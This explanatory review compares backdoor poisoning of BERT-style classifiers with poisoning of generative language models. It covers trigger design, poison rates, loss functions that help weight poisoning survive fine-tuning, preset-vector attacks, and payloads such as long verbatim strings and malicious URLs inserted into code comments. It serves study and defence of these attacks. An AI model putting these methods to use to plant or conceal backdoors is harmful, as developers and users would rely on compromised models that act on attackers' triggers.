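# Backdoor poisoning of generative language models compared with BERT-style encoders

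## What is a backdoor, and how do encoders and generators differ?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves as its developer intended on ordinary inputs, but does what the attacker wants when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. NIST, the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). That year, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any picture with the patch into the attacker's class. Researchers soon applied the idea to language models, at first mostly to those that sort text into categories and later to those that generate it. Most language models people now use generate text,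 so it matters how far the older findings apply to them.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to mark film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker who wants one film to look good slips a few doctored reviews into the training set. The model learns to link the film's title (the trigger) with the label "positive" (the payload). Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested nearly the same attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a retrained variant of Google's BERT, on 67,439 labelled sentences and added up to 50 poison examples. One of their triggers was the title of a James Bond film. With 50 examples that mentioned the title, the model labelled all 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. Although RoBERTa is now an old model, this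 small drop still shows why backdoors are hard to notice. The attacker also doesn't need to be present to activate the backdoor, because any honest reviewer who names the film will do so.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 50 in 67,439, or about 0.07%. The rate alone is a poor guide to how much work an attacker has to do, because the number of poisoned examples needed can stay roughly the same as the training set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens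 (word pieces) and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The formal definition is short. In the notation of Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, x is an input, t the trigger, and g(x, t) the input after the attacker has applied the trigger. The training set holds clean pairs (x, y) and poisoned pairs (g(x, t), y\*), where y\* is the response the attacker wants. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

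−Σ log p(y | x, θ)

over all the pairs together. Nothing in the sum sets the poisoned pairs apart, and the training algorithm fits them as it fits any others. Iwahana and colleagues write this for generators, but it holds for a classifier too if y is a label instead of a text.

### Poisoned data and poisoned models

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others also include attacks in which the attacker trains the model. Fendley and colleagues call the first kind of attack data poisoning and the second model poisoning. In data poisoning, the victim uses their own procedure to train the model on a dataset that contains the attacker's examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure or the weights, perhaps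 with a specially written loss function, and hands over a finished model. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face risks model poisoning without ever seeing the training data.

A gradient measures how a loss changes with a model's inputs or weights. An attacker who trains the model already has the gradients, so needing them is a restriction just for an attacker who only poisons the data. The distinction between these two attackers is not completely clear, because, as Fendley and colleagues note, many data-poisoning papers assume that the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use.

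Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are right. A scathing review of the film labelled "positive" is dirty-label poison, while a favourable review that mentions the film and has the same label is clean-label poison, because a human checker would accept it. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that clean-label poison would still work if the victim replaced the submitted labels. According to NIST, it usually requires more examples. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the examples but not the labels, whereas Fendley and colleagues ask whether a human labeller would call the label correct. The two definitions mostly cover the same attacks. Under either definition, a clean-label example can still look abnormal, since an attacker can leave the label alone and put something odd in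 the text.

### Where the poison gets in

A BERT-style classifier typically goes through two stages of training, and a modern chatbot goes through more. The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the stage. NIST calls attackers white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know almost nothing, and gray-box if they know something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

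In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, much of it from the public web, so an attacker only needs to publish something that the developer later collects. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add documents amounting to at most 0.1% of the corpus and has no access to the architecture, tokenizer, clean data, training settings or deployment details. Their one assumption is that the documents land at random positions in the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, that poisoning 0.1% of the corpus was enough for three of their four attacks to leave a measurable effect after the developer had turned the model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues have since given reason to measure poisoning by the number of documents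 instead of their percentage of the corpus.

In task fine-tuning, the developer continues training a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews. This is the usual setting for attacks on BERT. Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert a few examples and does not know the victim model's parameters, but can guess its architecture because most developers of a given kind of system choose the same one. The attacker can then craft the poisoned examples using stand-in models and hope that they also work on the victim's model.

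Generators often go through instruction tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes on many tasks at once, each stated as a written instruction with an answer. Developers want as many tasks as possible, and some large public collections are open to contributions from anyone. Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker can place about 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and cannot see the victim model's weights during training. Their attacker also works with a stand-in, an instruction-tuned model of the attacker's own. The new risk at this stage is that a backdoor planted in a handful of tasks may also be active in tasks the attacker never poisoned.

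Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes last. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker at this stage is an annotator or someone who can tamper with the annotations. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) reports that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model, but that the backdoor needed higher and probably impractical rates to survive the reinforcement learning that follows. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Mo and colleagues, concludes from several such studies that a small fraction of poisoned preference data can change the final model as well. That is a stronger conclusion than the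 2023 paper's, which recommends repeating the test on larger models.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, adds in-context learning to this list. Here the attacker tampers with the worked examples in a prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it falls outside the definition of a backdoor as something planted in training.

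### Three architectures

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, represents each token as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer through attention, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. The architectures differ in which other tokens attention can use.

| Architecture | What goes in | What each token can attend to | What comes out |
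|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder model: BERT with a classification layer | The whole text at once | Every token, before and after it | One score per label |
| Encoder-decoder model: T5 | The whole text, through the encoder | Input tokens: the whole input. Output tokens: the whole input and the output so far | Text, one token at a time |
| Decoder-only model: GPT-2, Llama | One sequence, the prompt followed by the answer so far | Itself and the tokens before it | Text, one token at a time |

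To classify text with BERT, developers usually feed the final vector of a special marker at the front of the text to a small classification layer, which outputs one probability per label. In a sentiment classifier with two labels, a backdoor can at most switch the answer from one label to the other, so the attacker has very little choice of payload.

T5 and the decoder-only models generate autoregressively, which means that each new token depends on the input and on the tokens already written. The probability of an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is a product:

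p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A generative model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the payload can be a single word, a paragraph in another language or gibberish. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger can't affect how the model processes the words before it. A trigger anywhere in the prompt can still affect the whole answer, because the answer comes after the prompt.

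A generator can classify text by writing a label such as "positive", and much of the research on poisoned generators tests them this way. An experiment that attacks a generator may therefore measure its classifications rather than its free text. Even on the same classification task, generators and encoders differ in how easily they take on new labels. An encoder's classification layer is tied to one set of labels, so moving a poisoned two-label sentiment classifier to a dataset with six kinds of question requires a new layer and more training. A generator can write the new labels as words. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, give this as one reason an attack on an instruction-tuned model can transfer to another dataset without retraining.

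Developers adapt all these models by fine-tuning, which means continuing their training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model, and two methods that need less appear repeatedly in the backdoor literature. Prefix-tuning freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of extra vectors, which every layer treats as if they came before the input. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also freeze the original weights, but add a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Xu and colleagues used LoRA to poison Llama 2 because they lacked the computing power for full fine-tuning. Adapter files are small and easy to share, and Liu and colleagues warn that users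 often download them from public repositories without knowing that one may carry a backdoor.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoored classifier by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful attack needs a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model.

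Suppose the test set for the film-review classifier holds 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, none of which mentions the film. The poisoned model labels 938 of the 1,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93.8%. An unpoisoned model gets 940 right, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The tester then adds the film's title to the 500 negative reviews, and the poisoned model labels 450 of them positive. The ASR is 450 out of 500, or 90%.

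The second test leaves out the positive reviews because a model can correctly call them positive without a backdoor. The unpoisoned model does so for 470 of them. If it also mistakes 30 of the negative reviews for positive ones, a tester who used all 1,000 reviews would report an "ASR" of 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore count only test examples whose true label is not the attacker's target. Some of the 450 successes may also be ordinary mistakes. To account for such mistakes, Wallace and colleagues report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same error on the same sentences. Free text has no fixed label to check against, so researchers have to find other measures.

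### The claim about gradients

The literature describes two kinds of search, both of which can use gradients. Trigger optimisation searches for the trigger itself, for example the string of words that most reliably flips a prediction. Poison-example optimisation starts with a fixed trigger and searches for the training examples that will teach it best. The attacker with the film title doesn't need trigger optimisation, because the attack is meant to target that title, but might well want poison-example optimisation.

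Xu and colleagues, who introduce an attack on instruction-tuned models, write that existing methods "have focused mainly on poisoning BERT-like encoder models". They name one exception, the attack on autoregressive models by Wan and colleagues, but say of it that "they require gradient to perform costly trigger optimization". They present their own method as gradient-free by contrast. Their description of the earlier attack may be wrong about both the gradients and the purpose of the search. Wan and colleagues also call their method "gradient-free", and their attacker chooses the trigger phrase before the search begins.

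## Why did most early research attack BERT-style classifiers?

Surveys support Xu and colleagues' remark that earlier work had focused on BERT-like encoders. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts representative papers by task. It lists about 50 attack papers under sentiment analysis and 28 under toxic-comment detection, compared with eight under machine translation and five under summarisation. Papers that tested several tasks are listed under each, but the gap is too wide for this to explain it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most work attacks text classification, and that reports of backdoors in generated text come largely from research on large language models.

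Early attacks targeted classifiers more consistently than they targeted BERT. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) lists pretrained models such as BERT and recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, as the two main kinds of victim model. The first study devoted to backdoors in text, by Dai and colleagues in 2019, attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews. A few researchers did attack systems that generate text, and Xu and He's tutorial, *Security Challenges in Natural Language Processing Models*, describes two attacks from 2021 on machine translation. But the preference for classifiers lasted well into the chatbot era. In 2023, *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, used poisoned examples written by ChatGPT to attack BERT and a recurrent classifier.

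### Where the preference came from

Early backdoor attacks on text were adapted from attacks on image classifiers. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces them to BadNets, the 2017 attack on image classifiers by Gu and colleagues, and notes that researchers had developed most backdoor methods for images. Adapting BadNets to text took little change. A sentence replaced the picture, an odd word replaced the patch, and the target was still a class label. *Hidden Killer* defines a textual backdoor for a classifier and adds that the definition "can be adapted to other NLP models trivially", though it tests only classifiers. The trigger was the hard part to adapt. Sheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an image slightly because pixel values are continuous, whereas a changed word is easy to see. This helps explain why so much of the early work on text focused on making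 triggers less conspicuous and continued to attack classifiers.

Success is also easy to measure in classification, because a tester only has to compare the predicted label with the target. We can only infer that this influenced researchers' choices. For question answering, according to Sheng and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the model's answer matches one the attacker fixed in advance or lies inside the trigger sentence. For open-ended generation, researchers have measured the share of responses that contain toxic language, which requires a reliable way to recognise it. A classifier experiment can also be smaller, since Dai and colleagues found that the choice of target label hardly affects the result, so testing one label is enough.

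Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason, that a model may learn the link between trigger and target more easily when the target is a label. They do not test this.

The computation needed to train large generators was probably one reason. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, roughly 1,600 times as many. Qi and colleagues observe that most people cannot train a model like GPT-3 from scratch, and say they chose the base version of BERT over the large one to save energy. But computation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 was a small generator with public weights. Qi and colleagues already used it in their experiments to filter out clumsy poisoned sentences, but never attacked it.

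Shared datasets then gave researchers a reason to keep attacking BERT, because a new attack is easier to judge on the same data as earlier ones. The most common dataset was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The version that Qi and colleagues used has 6,920 training sentences, averaging 19 words each. Li and colleagues say that they follow Qi and colleagues in their choice of victim models and measures, and they reuse two of the three datasets.

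Finally, many of the language models in use at the time classified text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, mention content filters, fraud detection, essay grading, and legal and medical filtering. To get a message past a spam filter, an attacker needs only one wrong label. Kurita and colleagues also worried about developers downloading pretrained weights from public sources and fine-tuning them, which was how most developers used BERT. The papers document both concerns, but it is only a reasonable guess that researchers neglected generators because few people relied on them yet.

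### Rare words and inserted sentences

The simplest attacks on BERT follow BadNets closely. The attacker inserts a trigger into some training sentences and changes their labels to the target. The rare-word version uses a meaningless string such as "cf", placed at random in the sentence. The inserted-sentence version, from Dai and colleagues, uses a short fixed sentence about having watched a film.

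Kurita and colleagues give two reasons why a trigger word has to be rare. A common word would set off the backdoor on ordinary inputs, and somebody would notice. Later training on clean data would also overwrite what the model had learned about a common word, because it would keep appearing with correct labels.

Two groups measured these attacks and a syntactic attack, in which the trigger is a sentence structure, on BERT with the SST-2 dataset. Both used dirty-label poison.

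| Trigger | Tested by | Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of unpoisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Qi and colleagues | 20% | 100% | 90.88% | 92.20% |
| Inserted sentence | Qi and colleagues | 20% | 100% | 90.82% | 92.20% |
| Sentence structure | Qi and colleagues | 20% | 98.18% | 90.93% | 92.20% |
| Rare word | Li and colleagues | about 15% | 100% | 91.27% | 91.87% |
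| Inserted sentence | Li and colleagues | about 15% | 100% | 91.05% | 91.87% |
| Sentence structure | Li and colleagues | about 15% | 97.59% | 89.95% | 91.87% |

The success rates are close to perfect, but poisoning this much of the data makes the attack easy. A rate of 20% on SST-2 means nearly 1,400 poisoned sentences, whereas Wallace and colleagues needed 50 for their film-title attack on RoBERTa. Qi and colleagues tuned the rate to maximize ASR while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below two percentage points. An attacker could poison that much by publishing a whole dataset or a finished model, but not by slipping a few examples into someone else's dataset.

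These results come from small models that developers have largely replaced, and rare-word triggers did not transfer well to small generators. Rare words, fixed phrases and sentence structures are still standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses all three to test a new defence, with triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class.

### Sentence structure and style as triggers

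An inserted word or sentence is easy to spot. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 ordinary ones and asked people which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 72.5 out of 100 for rare words and 86.8 for inserted sentences. F1 combines the share of poisoned sentences they caught with the share of sentences they flagged that were poisoned. A filter that deletes out-of-place words cut the rare-word attack's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 40%.

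For this reason Qi and colleagues looked for a trigger that adds nothing to the sentence, and chose grammatical structure. The attacker starts with twenty sentence patterns that a paraphrasing program handles well and picks the rarest in the training data. In their experiments this was a subordinate clause followed by the main clause, so "The film is dull because nobody in it changes" would become "Because nobody in it changes, the film is dull". The program rewrites some training sentences in this pattern, and the attacker gives them the target label. On these sentences the annotators' F1 score was 9.9, and the word filter reduced the ASR by only 0.16 percentage points.

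The attack worked better with a rare trigger pattern than with a common one. With a pattern that already accounted for 32% of the training sentences, the attack success rate on SST-2's validation set was 88.9% and clean accuracy was 86.6%. With the rarest pattern, at 0.01%, these rose to 96.9% and 90.4%. This is probably because ordinary sentences that contain the trigger keep their correct labels and so contradict the poisoned examples.

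Qi and colleagues also propose that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they are better at recognising sentence structure. They tested this by training a small classifier on each model's internal representations to tell rewritten sentences from originals. It was right 78.4% of the time for the recurrent network, 96.6% for poisoned BERT, and 93.2% for poisoned BERT after further training on clean data. They say these results are proportional to the ASR, but the ASR was 93.1% for the recurrent network and 91.5% for BERT after the clean training, so the model that recognised structure less well was slightly easier to attack. This comparison is also a poor test of the idea because only BERT received the extra clean training.

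The near-perfect ASR of the syntactic attack also depends on short inputs. When Li and colleagues tried the attack on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which average 79 and 136 words, its ASR on BERT dropped to 43.7% and 42.6%, while the rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers stayed above 99%. According to Li and colleagues, the paraphrasing program works poorly on more than one sentence, and in one of their examples it reduces a complaint about a fake silver product to a single vague clause. They were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to make this one perform well, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers who tested only on SST-2 would have overrated the method.

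The same research group tried a still less definite trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a program that rewrites a sentence in one of five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, romantic poetry or song lyrics. The attacker selects the style that the victim model finds easiest to distinguish from ordinary text, rewrites some of the training sentences in it, and changes their labels. Because a style is harder to learn than a fixed word, Qi and colleagues also change the training loss to

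L = Lₜ + Lₐ

Lₜ is the usual task loss, and Lₐ is the loss of a second classifier, attached to the same model, that predicts whether each training sentence is poisoned. Adding Lₐ pushes the model to represent the style clearly. It also makes the attack a form of model poisoning, because it changes the loss.

On BERT and two smaller variants of it, the ASR was above 90% in almost all cases, slightly lower than for inserted triggers when the victim had no defence. That figure may be too high. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the possibility that rewriting a sentence in another style changes its true label. If a negative review becomes positive, a model that labels it "positive" is correct, but the tester counts a successful attack. Qi and colleagues found weak evidence of this problem in a separate experiment without any backdoor. They collected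 restyled sentences that fooled a classifier, and human judges found that only 49.5% of a sample had kept their original sentiment. Those sentences are not typical, because a sentence could be counted as fooling the classifier when its meaning had changed.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) describes a similar attack, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applies the idea to large language models.

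### Poisoning the weights before fine-tuning

Developers who download BERT normally fine-tune it on their own data, which may erase a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. The attacker publishes poisoned pretrained weights and has no control over what the victim does next. The attacker must know the victim's intended task and have either the victim's dataset or one for a similar task.

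Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives triggered inputs the target label, and L_FT the loss that the victim will minimise during fine-tuning. If the victim takes one training step of size η from weights θ, the poisoning loss changes by approximately

−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, and the dot for the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. When the product is negative, the whole expression is positive, so the poisoning loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore have the attacker minimise

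L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term adds a penalty only when the gradients conflict, and λ sets its strength. An inner product of −2 gives a penalty of 2λ, while +2 gives none. Training therefore favours weights where the victim's first fine-tuning steps will do little harm to the backdoor.

The other half of the method exploits the rarity of the trigger. A rare token seldom appears in the victim's data, so fine-tuning barely changes its embedding, the vector that the model starts from when it reads that token. Before training the poisoned model, Kurita and colleagues find ten words that are strongly associated with the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews, and average their embeddings:

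v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

They replace the trigger's embedding with this average. The model then starts out treating the meaningless trigger as something like a general word of praise, and training with the penalty builds on that.

In the main experiment, half of the examples in the attacker's training set contained triggers. The victim then fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on clean SST-2 data. The ASR, which Kurita and colleagues call the label flip rate, was 100%, and clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for unpoisoned BERT. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies instead of meaningless strings, the ASR was again 100% and clean accuracy was 92%, so a firm could in principle use the attack to improve its own reviews.

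The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker's data compare with the victim's. When the attacker had only longer film reviews from IMDb, ordinary BadNets-style training gave an attack success rate of 14.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.1%, while the full method achieved 100% and 92.2%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, ordinary training also reached 100%, and the full method's only advantage was slightly higher clean accuracy. Spam detection was harder to attack. Even with the victim's own dataset, the full method made the model pass only 57.8% of triggered spam, possibly because spam contains many other signs that it is spam.

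The attack success rate on SST-2 also fell when the victim trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, to 63.1% if the attacker had the victim's data and to between 50% and 56% otherwise. Kurita and colleagues suggest a high learning rate as a countermeasure, though in these runs it also lowered unpoisoned BERT's accuracy by two percentage points.

The attack by Kurita and colleagues relies heavily on gradients to train the weights, but they choose the triggers by hand. They contrast this with earlier attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged and search for a string of words that already misleads it. The syntactic and style attacks do search for a trigger, but they compare only twenty patterns or five styles and need no gradients to construct them. Encoder attacks before instruction tuning therefore did not generally involve compute-intensive trigger optimisation.

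### Backdoors in the encoder's output vector

Kurita's attacker has to know what the victim will use the model for. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by exploiting how an encoder passes its output to a classifier. The classification layer receives only the final vector of the special marker at the start of the text, so an attacker who controls that vector controls the layer's entire input, whatever the task.

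The attacker makes two copies of pretrained BERT, freezes one as a reference, and trains the other. Call the output vectors of the trained copy T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, where T₀ belongs to the special marker, and those of the frozen copy T₀′, T₁′, …, Tₙ′. On clean text the training minimises

Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors, so this term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. On text with the trigger, the loss is

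MSE(T₀, V) + Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′), summed over i ≥ 1

The attacker fixes a vector V in advance, for instance one whose entries are all 1. The poisoned encoder learns to output roughly V for any text that contains the trigger. This process uses no task labels.

The victim later adds a classification layer G and fine-tunes the model. The predicted label for a triggered input is then G(V), as long as fine-tuning hasn't moved the vector far from V. The attacker knows V but not G. The layer's weights start out random, and their final values depend on the victim's dataset and training run, so the trigger may produce different labels for two victims who download the same poisoned model. The attacker can learn the label only by sending triggered text to the finished system.

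Suppose there are two labels, and the layer answers "positive" when w · v + b is greater than zero, where v is the vector it receives and w and b are values learned in fine-tuning. A text with a trigger tied to the vector V scores w · V + b, but an attacker who doesn't know w and b can't tell whether that score is positive or negative. The attacker can plant two triggers, one tied to V and the other to −V. Their scores are w · V + b and −w · V + b, which have opposite signs whenever w · V is larger in absolute value than b. One trigger then produces "positive" and the other "negative", and the attacker can find out which is which with a few queries.

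When a task has more labels, the attacker needs more triggers and can't be sure of reaching every label. Shen and colleagues plant several triggers at once and propose two ways of choosing the vectors to cover as many labels as possible. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has an easier job, because any trigger works on inputs whose true label differs from the label the trigger produces.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on twelve classification datasets with BERT, XLNet, BART and several BERT variants. They also attacked named entity recognition, in which a model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place name and so on. This task uses every token's output vector, so the attacker has to set them all. They report success across these models and tasks, but they replaced ASR with two measures of their own: how many times the attacker must insert a trigger to cause an error,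 and how much of the text the triggers take up. This makes their results hard to compare with the percentages for the other attacks. They also uploaded a poisoned model to Hugging Face, which confirmed the threat.

Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues proposed a closely related method in 2021, usually called the neuron-level backdoor attack. It also trains a pretrained model to produce preset output vectors for triggered inputs, which the later classification layer turns into labels.

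BadPre, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, also works without knowledge of the victim's task but doesn't use a preset vector. As Xu and He explain, it corrupts BERT's pretraining exercise of guessing hidden words in a text. When a text contains the trigger, the attacker replaces the correct answers with random words. The encoder learns to misread triggered text, and classifiers built on it inherit the fault. This gives the attacker even less control over the label than a preset vector does, because the attacker trains the encoder only to give wrong answers.

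Backdoors that use preset vectors leave a visible trace in a model's internal representations. *Patronus* (2025), a study of how to detect such backdoors, plotted these representations for clean and triggered inputs to a BERT model poisoned with Shen and colleagues' method. The triggered inputs formed a dense cluster well apart from the clean ones.

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a pretrained BERT-style encoder can't be sure which label the trigger will produce, because the classification layer is added later. A generator normally comes with its output layer already trained, so an attacker can train the model on the exact words of the payload before the victim downloads it.

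## What changes when the output is text instead of a label?

A poisoned classifier has to make only one wrong prediction, whereas a generator meant to write out an attacker's sentence has to make many predictions in a row, any of which can deviate from that sentence. Text output gives the attacker a far wider choice of payloads, but it is harder to tell whether a training example is mislabelled or whether an attack has worked.

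### The two training objectives

On each training example, a classifier minimises the cross-entropy of one label,

−log p(c | x)

where x is the input and c is the label in the dataset. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gives it a probability of 0.9. A generator minimises the same quantity summed over the tokens of the answer:

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

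*Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective for both an encoder-decoder model and a decoder-only model. Each term in the sum is a separate classification problem whose labels are the whole vocabulary. If the payload is a single token, such as "positive", the sum has one term, and the objective differs from a classifier's only in the number of possible answers.

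Dirty-label poison teaches a classifier one association, between the trigger and the target label. A generator learns different associations at different positions in the payload. During training, it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. At the first token of a fixed payload, only the trigger reliably distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. From the second token on, the model can also use the beginning of the payload, which may be enough to predict the rest. The model therefore learns to start the payload when the trigger is present and to continue the payload once it has started.

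A fixed payload also appears in training far more often than any clean answer. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset of 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Over three passes, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. They found that poisoned models write such payloads with unusually high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock". A poison rate of 10% is high, but even with 50 poisoned examples, the model would train on the payload 150 times.

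Other payloads are less definite training targets. If the attacker wants an ordinary summary with one false phrase added, most tokens in the poisoned answer are the same as in a clean one, so only a few train the backdoor. If the attacker wants a hostile tone towards a company, every poisoned answer may be worded differently. The model then has no fixed string to memorise, and training has to shift the probabilities of many words slightly, for instance by making "reckless" more likely and "bold" less likely.

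### Why the first tokens matter most

Suppose that a payload has 20 tokens, and that the model gives each one a probability of 0.95 as long as all the earlier ones were right. The probability of the full string is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each token has a probability of 0.99 instead, the probability that the full payload appears is about 0.82. Small differences in per-token probability therefore have a large effect on whether a long payload appears in full.

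The first tokens matter most because the later probabilities apply only if the payload has begun correctly. A model that writes a different first token continues from that token and will usually produce an ordinary answer. Consider a second model that gives the first token a probability of 0.4 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.999. It writes the full payload 39% of the time, close to the 36% for the model above, but 60% of its answers contain none of the payload. The model above writes at least the first ten tokens in 60% of its answers, so many of its failures contain at least half of the payload. Raising the second model's first-token probability to 0.9 would raise its success rate to 88%.

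The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes BAIT, a backdoor detection method that relies on this dependence between tokens. Its developers prove, under certain assumptions, that a tester can bring out the payload without knowing the trigger. If the tester appends the payload's first token to enough ordinary prompts, the average probability of each later payload token stays high. They warn that in practice a payload token may not rank first, in which case the method misses it.

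Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, report figures that fit the same pattern. They trained two models to refuse with one fixed sentence when a trigger appeared. On prompts without the trigger, that sentence had an average log-probability per token of −0.27 in one model and −0.49 in the other, or typical token probabilities of 0.76 and 0.61. Yet the models refused only 2% to 5.5% of these prompts. A very unlikely first token followed by near-certain ones would explain both the high averages and the rare refusals. In a 20-token sentence, a first token with probability 0.005 and 19 others with probability 0.999 give an average log-probability of −0.27.

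### What sampling does to success

The percentages in these examples assume that the model samples each token at random according to its probability. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so a payload whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 appears every time. A classifier likewise outputs whichever label scores highest.

Greedy decoding can also hide a backdoor. If the first payload token has a probability of 0.4 and an ordinary word has 0.45, greedy decoding always picks the ordinary word, while sampling would start the payload in 40% of answers.

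Many systems let the developer adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. In the earlier example of a 20-token payload, suppose the model gives each payload token a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative the remaining 0.05. With the same weights and trigger, the full payload appears about 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and less than 2% of the time at a temperature of 2.

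Both Wang et al. and Mansurov et al. test with greedy decoding. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but the success rate may be different in a product that samples its output. The difference matters less to an attacker who can submit the trigger repeatedly, because at a success rate of 36%, five independent attempts produce the payload at least once 89% of the time.

### The range of payloads

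Jiang and colleagues describe attacks that change the meaning of a generator's answer, add harmful or misleading content to it, or replace it with something unrelated. Fendley and colleagues classify payloads by how the attacker defines success. A "concrete task" is a predefined operation on the output, such as inserting a specific word or changing a label to a specific alternative. A "meta-task" is a property that the output must have, such as containing an insult, and many different outputs can satisfy it. A function scores each output for that property between 0 and 1.

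The clearest concrete task is to output a fixed string. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), a fine-tuned model reproduced responses of up to 10,000 characters verbatim when the trigger appeared. The paper's threat model is an attacker who needs precise output, such as a cryptographic key or executable code. Unless the model decodes greedily, the memorisation must be almost perfect. If 10,000 characters come to about 2,500 tokens, each token needs an average probability of about 0.9997 for the full string to appear in half of sampled answers.

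A backdoor that inserts a phrase leaves the rest of the answer intact. In one such payload, from *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), the model adds the attacker's web address to a comment explaining a piece of code. The comment can still be accurate, so a reader has less reason to distrust the address.

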